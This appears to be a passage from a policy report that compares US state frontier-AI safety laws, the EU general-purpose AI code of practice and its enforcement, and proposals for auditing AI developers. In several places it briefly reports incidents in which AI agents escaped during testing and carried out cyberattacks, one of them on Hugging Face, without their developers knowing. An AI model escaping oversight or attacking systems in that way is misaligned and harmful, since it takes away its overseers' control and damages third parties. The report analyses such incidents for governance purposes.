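Supporters of preemption say companies can't be expected to follow a different law in every state. The policy analyst Adam Thierer told Congress that states were importing European-style regulation, and urged it to adopt a national policy promptly (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). Levi and colleagues also describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* disputes that description. It reviewed the AI laws that states passed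 from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus. The review covers AI laws of every kind and ends before Illinois acted.

For safety frameworks, the texts of the laws are better evidence, and they conflict little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common regulatory model, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise groups them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer could meet all three reporting deadlines by sending every report within 72 hours, and could use one framework in all three states if it were detailed enough for New York. The audit and registration duties add to developers' burdens, but they don't contradict the other states' laws. The objection would be stronger if many more states passed laws with different definitions.

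Opponents of preemption would often accept a federal law if it were strong enough. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's law, he said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, would permit only narrow preemption, and only by a federal law that met minimum conditions. It thinks the government must at first provide independent assurance itself, because no private market for it exists yet. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judges it worse than nothing as written because it would displace so many state laws.

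Preemption would also affect how easily the rules can be kept up to date. Any of the three legislatures can strengthen its law after an incident, and the others can copy what works, as New York and Illinois copied California. A preemptive federal law would end that unless it allowed exceptions. A well-staffed federal agency with the power to revise the requirements might adapt them faster than three legislatures could, but if the law fixed the requirements in statute, they could become as outdated as OSHA's list of dangerous chemicals.

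The states' laws already include a milder alternative. California and New York may recognise a federal incident-reporting requirement that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer can then choose to follow it instead. Illinois allows the same substitution for its whole act, but only if the federal law also requires equivalent outside audits. If the federal standard later becomes too weak to qualify, California and New York must revoke their recognition, and Illinois must update its guidance.

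By early December 2026, federal action still consisted largely of temporary measures. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2 December 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. It lists mandatory testing before release, support for independent evaluations and an industry self-regulator among the more durable ideas under discussion. Unless Congress intervenes, New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for California's first official advice on its definitions.

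## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Article 55 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" only four duties. They must test the models, including with deliberate attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and the computers that hold them. A voluntary code of practice turns these duties into a safety management system.

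A systemic risk is a risk that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or fundamental rights. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

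### The framework and the risk assessment

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. A firm that signs must first write a safety framework. For each risk, the framework normally defines measurable levels of dangerous capability, called "tiers", and outlines the safeguards the firm would need at each one. The firm must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached. It chooses when during development to run quick tests, such as after a certain amount of training.

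Before it releases a model, the firm carries out a full risk assessment. It must always examine four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It must also look for others,. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the firm must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

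Suppose a developer sets three tiers of biological weapons risk. In the first, the model is no more useful than a web search. In the second, it saves a trained biologist time, and in the third, it lets a novice do a biologist's work. In testing, a new model scores near the top of the second tier. The developer must include a safety margin because its testers may not have found everything the model can do, so it might apply the third tier's safeguards already.

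The firm then explains its decision in a "model report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The firm must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which lets officials check whether the test measured what the firm claims. It may redact the report only on the basis of national security law. The public may see much less, because the firm has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

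### Responsibility, outside testers and incident reports

The code divides responsibility for risk inside the firm into four parts. In the arrangement it recommends, a board committee oversees the system, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their departments create. Another executive, who must not run those departments, supports and monitors their work. An internal audit function, with outside help "as appropriate", tells the board whether the system is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offers a detailed checklist for this division because it is the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

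Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture. One example of evidence in the code is an anonymous survey showing that staff understand the framework and feel able to raise concerns. Such a survey could expose the kind of confusion the expert panel found at Boeing, but the code does not require one.

Independent outside evaluators, as well as the firm's own staff, must normally test each model. There are two exceptions. A firm may skip outside tests if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It may also skip them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough time for most tests.

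A weakness of the second exception is that a model released before the code's publication can serve as the reference even if it never went through the full assessment, provided that the firm knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Outside testing also differs from an audit. A tester can find that a model gives dangerous help with a virus, but would not normally check whether the firm's risk committee has met.

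The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. The firm must report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

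The five-day category includes cyberattacks even if no one is hurt, so an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face fits it more easily than it fits California's definition of a critical incident. The developer must still decide whether a breach was "serious", and *EU AI Act*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting among the questions the code leaves unanswered. A near miss doesn't need its own report, but it can force the developer to review its framework.

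### What signing changes

Signing the code gives a firm an agreed way to demonstrate compliance and gives the AI Office a text to check the firm against. Signing doesn't conclusively prove that the firm has met its legal duties. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The Commission also said that, for an initial period, it would treat signatories that fell short of the code as acting in good faith and would help them rather than penalise them, according to *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry. The briefing says this period ended in August 2025, but it probably means August 2026, because the Commission could not enforce the rules before that date.

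A developer that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties and may meet them in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)). But if it follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard, Article 53 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" (The Art of Service's compliance guide *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56*). For instance, it could give officials continuous access to test results instead of a report every six months, but it would have to persuade them that this was as good.

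The code therefore influences firms that reject it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers before the regulator, writes that the AI Office now expects developers either to have signed the code or to comply with its chapters another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Under Article 56, the Commission could also approve the code by an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" throughout the EU (text reproduced by ai-act-law.eu).

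### How quickly each part can change

The European system has several layers, and they can change at very different speeds.

| What changes | Who changes it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model report | The firm | Every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions, or sooner if its justification weakens |
| Safety framework | The firm | Assessment every 12 months, or sooner after certain events |
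| "State of the art" | Researchers and developers | No formal step |
| Text of the code | AI Office and signatories | No interval in Article 56; the first version took about ten months |
| Computing threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months for objections, plus drafting |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | No fixed date |

In its yearly assessment of the framework, the firm checks whether its procedures suit its models, including those it expects to have over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed those procedures. It must record any breaches and the reasons for them, and plan remedies if it might break the framework again. If it updates the framework, it must add a log of what changed and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving the update internally.

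The firm must do an earlier assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its framework, or its compliance with it, "has been or will be materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give examples such as a new way of developing models, safeguards that have become less effective, and serious incidents or near misses, including near misses with a similar model at another firm. When one developer's agents escape from a test, its competitors may therefore have to re-examine their own frameworks. None of the American state laws requires this.

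No numerical threshold triggers this review, so a firm can argue that an escape at a rival is weak evidence about its own models. If the firm reviews its framework and decides not to change it, it doesn't have to report that conclusion to anyone. It must, however, keep a record of its key risk decisions and show it to the AI Office on request.

The firm can weaken its framework only so far, because every version must be at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond the best practice that developers accept. This works like OSHA's reference to good engineering practice. If researchers find a better way to bring out a model's hidden abilities, signatories have to match it without anyone amending the code. But the code doesn't list the methods that qualify, so a firm and the AI Office could disagree for a long time about whether a new technique already qualifies.

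Changing the code itself is slower. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage its review "as appropriate", in particular when new standards emerge (artificialintelligenceact.eu). In a statement on the day of publication, people who appear to be the chapter's drafters asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism along with the code (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The first version is a rough guide to how long a full rewrite could take. Its initial consultation closed in September 2024, and the final text came out in July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline.

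Signatories may also have to sign any update to the code, since the preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that they would need to. A firm that disliked a stricter version could then refuse to sign it, though it would have to defend its older methods as an adequate alternative.

The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the figure when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because better algorithms achieve the same abilities with less computing. It does so by a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. This comes close to indicator-based revision, because the law ties changes in its scope to technical progress.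 But the law doesn't specify how much progress makes a change necessary.

A harmonised standard could eventually replace the code as the usual way to show compliance. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. The third draft of the code described it as a possible bridge to such a standard and described the expected transition as gradual, but gave no date.

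### The performance indicators that disappeared

The code nearly included numerical indicators. Its first draft, in November 2024, promised key performance indicators, and a month later the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed examples of them for many of its measures. The indicators had been removed by March 2025.

| Indicator in the second draft | Target | Final text |
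|---|---|---|
| Identified risks with a tier defined as unacceptable | 100% | At least one tier that the model has not reached, where the firm uses tiers |
| Unreached tiers with an estimated date | 100% | An estimate only for going beyond the highest tier reached so far |
| Risks that the model report compares with and without safeguards | 100% | Comparison still required |
| Tests for the highest tier repeated every six months | 100% | Updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
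| Tests for lower tiers repeated every six months | 50% | No separate figure |
| Average number of kinds of evidence from outside the model, for the highest tier | 2 | As much as is "appropriate" for the risk |

Most of these indicators only restated a duty as a percentage. For example, a target of 100% adds little if the code already requires a firm to compare every risk with and without safeguards. But the last two rows set amounts that the final text leaves to the firm's judgement.

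None of the indicators in the table measured whether safeguards worked, for example by counting how often attackers got past a filter or how long staff took to notice an escaped agent. A firm with thorough documents but poor safeguards could have met every target, just as an airline like that could score well on the first-level questions in ICAO's checklist.

Two less visible changes between the second draft and the final text probably matter more. In the second draft, a firm's framework had to describe the intermediate milestones it expected before a model reached a new tier, "such as changes in certain quantitative indicators". A firm might have named a score on a laboratory-planning test, which could then have served as an alert level. The final text requires an estimated timeline and the assumptions behind it, but no milestones. It also drops the second draft's provision that tiers should,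 where possible, be on a "fixed and comparable scale" across firms.

The drafters gave very little explanation for dropping the indicators. In the European Commission's third draft, they wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead and that nobody should expect indicators in the final version. Their stated general aims for that draft were to streamline, clarify and simplify the code. The second draft suggests other possible reasons, though the drafters never said these were why they dropped the indicators. In that draft, they called the indicators preliminary, blamed a lack of time for the gaps, and worried about measures that firms could circumvent. A firm could meet a target for the number of tests, for instance, by running easy ones.

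An official can learn more about a particular model from a detailed report than from a percentage. But detailed reports are much harder to compare between firms or over several years, so the AI Office may struggle to notice a slow decline in safety across the industry. Norway's offshore regulator can see such trends because every company counts leaks in the same way.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

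The code also lets each firm set its own risk criteria. One developer could set the threshold for its highest biological risk tier at "helps a novice" and another at "helps a novice complete every step unaided", so the second could release a model the first would hold back. Critics object that this leaves the most important judgement to the company that profits from the release.

In November 2026, three groups that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computing a firm used and how its models scored (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

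The drafters' answer is mostly in their explanations of the text. They thought the best ways to measure and reduce these risks were still unsettled, and in the second draft they said they wanted to avoid too fixed a process that wouldn't suit such models. In their statement on publication day, they acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They also had some evidence that strict rules can backfire. Respondents had warned that if firms had to give officials the same reports they used for internal decisions, the firms' lawyers might insist on approving any research into systemic risks. The drafters removed that requirement.

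The final text does limit a firm's choice. The firm must set measurable tiers for each of the four main risks and justify to the AI Office why its criteria keep the risks acceptable. A firm that set no criteria or gave no reasons would fail these conditions. Officials would find it harder to judge a firm with plausible but lenient criteria, because they would need their own view of how much risk is too much, and the code doesn't supply one.

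Signatories to the code may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, even when rivals are catching up. But a firm could claim that its model adds little danger because a competitor already offers a similar one. The AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that argument, and if it did, each release could make the next one easier to justify.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, that maximum would be at least $15 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the American state laws. Developers have until 2027 to comply for models that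 were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025)).

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then do its own evaluation of a model.

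In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks their agents had carried out (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)), and on 6 November it sent further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said the firms had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. No reporting deadline can help then, because it starts to run only when the firm finds out.

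According to Uuk, the new questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the firms had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The last topic matters most for keeping frameworks up to date, because the answers could show whether the incidents led the firms to reassess their frameworks early, as the code intends.

It is disputed whether the Act applies, because the agents escaped during tests and some lawyers say the law covers only models already on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports this disagreement. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the rules would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico). If a court rejected this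 reading, the Act would offer little protection against escapes before release, although the code asks signatories to manage risks during development too.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

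## Who audits, and whether the audit can be trusted

A firm that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one whose findings it dislikes. Ship auditors work under this arrangement and differ widely in how often they find faults, but the shipping data cannot show whether the payment makes any of them lenient. An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers changed the auditors' incentives for half of the factories and compared the results over two years.

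### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant normally hires a certified private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The regulator trusted the audit reports so little that it barely reviewed them, even though its rules for auditors looked strict. It recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. No audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently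 not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. They assigned each of the 233 an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

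In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated:

d = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) / standard deviation of the re-check readings

They averaged d over six water pollutants and over three air pollutants, and took the mean of the two averages as the auditor's score. A score of zero meant the auditor and the colleges agreed on average, and a score of −0.5 meant the auditor's readings were half a standard deviation too low. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out, the score is better at detecting bias than carelessness. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

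Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old arrangement. The comparison showed that auditors there had falsely reported readings below the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, probably because a reading far below it would have attracted more attention.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two. The improvement therefore wasn't simply due to more honest firms taking part.

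About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. More honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

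The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one improved reporting. They found signs that the accuracy bonus improved it further, but this evidence is weaker because every auditor in the new arrangement became eligible for the bonus at the same time. They also argue that the changes depended on each other. Without re-checks, a better-paid auditor could still invent readings, and re-checks would do little if plants could still look for a lenient auditor.

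Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries. AI audits differ in at least one important way. A second team can repeat a smoke reading with the same instrument, but it cannot measure the quality of a safety framework that way. It could still repeat part of an AI auditor's work, for instance by rerunning a random sample of model tests or interviewing different employees.

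### Three questions an audit can answer

An auditor can ask whether a developer follows its safety framework, whether the framework meets the law, and whether it is adequate for the risk, and the answers can differ.

Suppose a developer wrote its framework when its main product was a chatbot. The framework requires staff to test each new model for dangerous answers about biology, and says in one sentence that managers supervise the company's internal use of its models. The company then starts running hundreds of AI agents with internet access on its own computers.

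| Question | What the auditor compares | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer follow its framework? | The framework and the staff's actual work | Pass, because staff ran every biology test |
| Does the framework meet the law? | The framework and the statute | Probably a pass, because it mentions every required topic |
| Is the framework adequate to the risk? | The framework and the current hazards | Fail, because nobody tests whether the agents can escape |

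An auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its framework could issue a clean report every year while the framework became increasingly outdated. These reports might even make managers less likely to revise the framework.

The chemical industry had both kinds of failure. At Texas City, an auditor could have found much of what was wrong by checking whether BP followed its own procedures. But at the fertiliser depot in West, Texas, even a perfect check against the federal rules would have missed the ammonium nitrate.

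Illinois's yearly audit covers the first two questions but not adequacy, which is the hardest to audit because the law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. Two competent auditors could disagree, and a developer could dismiss a bad finding as one firm's opinion. Asking the auditor only to list serious hazards that the framework does not address, without judging whether the total risk is acceptable, might avoid most of this problem.

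### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader audit. Auditors would verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would choose their own tests and criteria instead of accepting the developer's. This would bring them close to judging adequacy, although industry best practice can also lag behind a new hazard.

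The audit would cover the whole company, including its computers, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. It would also cover harms that the state laws don't, such as faulty medical information and addiction to AI.

The proposal grades audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much they can establish. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

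| Level | Access and what the auditor can conclude | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge particular systems | Starting point for all frontier developers |
| 2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Research and trials, because it isn't yet feasible |
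| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Research and trials, because it isn't yet feasible |

Depending on the level, auditors might need to see the inside of a model, the training process, governance records and how the company divides its computing power between projects. They would also interview staff. Level 1 matches the best of current practice, but most outside assessors now work only from public information and released products. Even a developer that met the recommended goal could deceive its auditor about something important.

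Under the proposal, auditors would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer held. For example, a finding that a filter blocked questions about weapons might lapse when the company changed the model behind the filter. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, review major changes and serious incidents as they happened, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, a report can become wrong within a month but remain the latest one for the rest of the year.

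To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose their financial ties and use standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction, would have to wait a set period. A body modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation. The proposal doesn't settle who should pay the auditor, but it calls for urgent study of alternatives to payment by the developer. Payment by the audited company was one of the arrangements that changed in Gujarat.

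Some contributors to the proposal work for METR or Apollo Research, which test AI models, or for the product-safety company UL Solutions. These organisations might gain work from an audit requirement. That is a reason to ask for evidence that each level of assurance is worth its cost, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Auditors inside the company

An outside auditor may visit once a year, but a developer can also have its own auditors working year-round. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a team that examines the company's safety controls and reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. The proposal is meant partly to help signatories of the European code of practice.

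The internal auditors could work at three levels:

| What they examine | Example of a question | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Does the filter still block dangerous answers when users try to trick it? | Fast | High |
| The systems around it | Would anyone notice an agent misusing its access? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Can the safety committee really stop a release? | Slowest | Low |

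Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. They also don't show whether a thief could copy the model. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would be about three releases out of date before the next audit. They recommend auditing different subjects on different schedules, because governance changes more slowly than models do.

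They see advantages in a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists. Employees could handle the most sensitive material, while the specialists would add skills and credibility. A company could also hand the whole audit to an outside firm, but this would expose more of its secrets in exchange for more independence.

An internal auditor still depends on the company for a salary, and managers may ignore the findings. BP's refineries had internal audits too. An outside auditor could help most by checking what happened to the internal findings. It could see how long each unresolved problem had been open and retest a random sample of the problems that managers had marked as fixed. This would resemble the re-checks in Gujarat and take much less time than auditing everything again. The internal team would find problems that an outside auditor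 who visits once a year would probably miss.

Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing outside checks cover company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Developers mostly hire outsiders to test for particular dangers, such as a model's hacking ability, and obtain ordinary security certificates.

### California's two laws on auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors before requiring anyone to use them. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, one to identify expert auditors and the other to register auditors and set rules for their conduct.

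The first law, whose enacted text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider each applicant's technical staff, methods and conflicts of interest, and develop procedures for suspending or removing auditors that fall short. A designated auditor may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

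The agency must also regularly review its criteria for choosing auditors and revise them as appropriate, taking account of new technology and best practice. It can do this without returning to the Legislature, but the law sets no interval for the reviews. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they also have an interest in criteria their employers can easily satisfy.

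The law expressly does not require a developer to hire a designated auditor. The main incentive to hire one is that a court may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from an AI system. An earlier version would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have given developers a stronger reason to seek certification, but also to choose a lenient certifier.

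An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, would also have let auditors go beyond compliance and assess a model against an "advanced safety standard". Legislators dropped that provision, and the enacted law defines an audit as an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Designated auditors must be able to assess risk, but the law provides no separate audit of whether a framework that complies with the law is adequate.

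From 1 January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, bars anyone from offering or carrying out this kind of audit without registering with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the auditor to report the scope and results, suggest ways to fix deficiencies where appropriate, and say whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must also disclose any important gaps in its access or evidence. This could be one of the law's most useful provisions, because readers could tell whether the auditor found no problems or had no means of checking for them.

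Registered auditors may not audit their own work or have interests that would impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit but can accept one as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version of the law required a 12-month wait. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's own standards instead of the law's independence rules.

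The Gujarat experiment suggests that a registry alone may not achieve much. The old system there also certified auditors and threatened to remove them, and it limited how many consecutive years an auditor could work for the same company, which California's law does not. California adds a public channel for reporting misconduct, which may help if an auditor's employees know that a report is false. But neither law assigns auditors to companies or requires anyone to repeat a sample of their work.

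Illinois's yearly audits begin on the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's registry is due. The first auditors in Illinois may therefore have no settled criteria to work from and no state-designated peers. Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026) by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on the California bills.

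### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company promised four layers of oversight: technical controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

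The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the accord's text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Controls could pass this test even if the company designed them to do too little. The accord also lets the companies choose the auditor and the method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to develop shared standards.

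The accord is stronger than the Illinois law on one point, because it requires the board committee to ensure that the company fixes the problems auditors find. But nobody can enforce that promise. It might still influence later law, since the signatories agreed that legislating these steps may make sense.

Two of the signatories had already promised closer scrutiny. In September, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic had committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, pledged to do the same. An evaluator present during training could notice a problem months before a yearly audit. Whether the evaluator could report it outside the company would depend on the terms of their access.

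Close contact may also make it harder for auditors to stay impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors are psychologically unable to be impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In their own study, incentives made auditors more truthful, but those auditors visited for a day at a time. Developers could reduce the risk by rotating embedded evaluators and letting an outside body choose and pay them.

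### Too few auditors, and objections on cost, secrecy and capture

There is no official count of qualified AI auditors, because California's registry doesn't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues consider the limited supply of auditors one of the most urgent obstacles, and warn that expanding it too quickly would lower quality. The shortage is probably worst for audits of the models themselves. Gomez and colleagues expect that people with ordinary computer security experience can do much of the work of auditing the systems around the models, and that established methods will work for auditing governance. Several firms could also share an audit if no single firm had all the skills.

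Rules on independence can make the shortage worse. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and a 12-month ban keeps recent employees from auditing the companies they know best. A longer ban would offer more protection but leave fewer candidates. But Illinois will require yearly audits of only a few developers at first, so it won't need hundreds of audit teams.

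Cost is another objection. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examined seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear sites and chemicals. It concluded that government-enforced standards would best protect AI models against theft and misuse but would also burden the industry most. Industry-run certification would cost companies less, but its standards might be weaker. The paper also found that such regimes work less well if any main element, such as enforcement, is weak, so money spent on audits may achieve little if nobody acts on the results.

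The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year to run. Registration fees can cover the cost of the enacted version, but if few auditors register, each could face a large fee, which might keep small firms out.

For a large developer, delay may matter more than the audit fee. If a full audit cost $5 million, that would be 1% of yearly revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the biggest companies. Holding back a model for a month could cost much more. Companies can limit delays by having governance and security audited between releases, but they can't avoid them entirely if an auditor has to test the final model before release.

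Developers also have good reasons for secrecy, since a leaked report could help competitors and attackers. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security experts they hire to attack their systems. A developer could show the most sensitive files to only a few members of the audit team, or use AI to summarise material it can't share, though the auditor would then have to trust that the summaries left out nothing important.

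The objection with the best evidence is capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they examine. The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors' concern for their reputation protects the public, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after it approved Enron's false accounts. But in Gujarat, as Duflo and colleagues explain, an auditor could profit from a reputation for leniency, because clients wanted lenient auditors. Illinois and California both ban fees that depend on results, but auditors still have an incentive to be lenient if the developer can choose a different auditor next year.

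The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse, because an auditor with only three clients could lose a third of its income by offending one of them. Lenient auditors would also be harder to identify by comparing how often each finds faults, since each would complete only a few audits a year. But with so few developers, the Gujarat remedy would be relatively easy to run. A state could collect a fixed fee from each developer, assign auditors from an approved list and pay a second team to repeat part of their work. Because few firms are qualified, the state might have to assign auditors more by expertise than at random, but developers could no longer pick the auditor most likely to pass them.

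## Proposals for revising AI safety requirements by indicator

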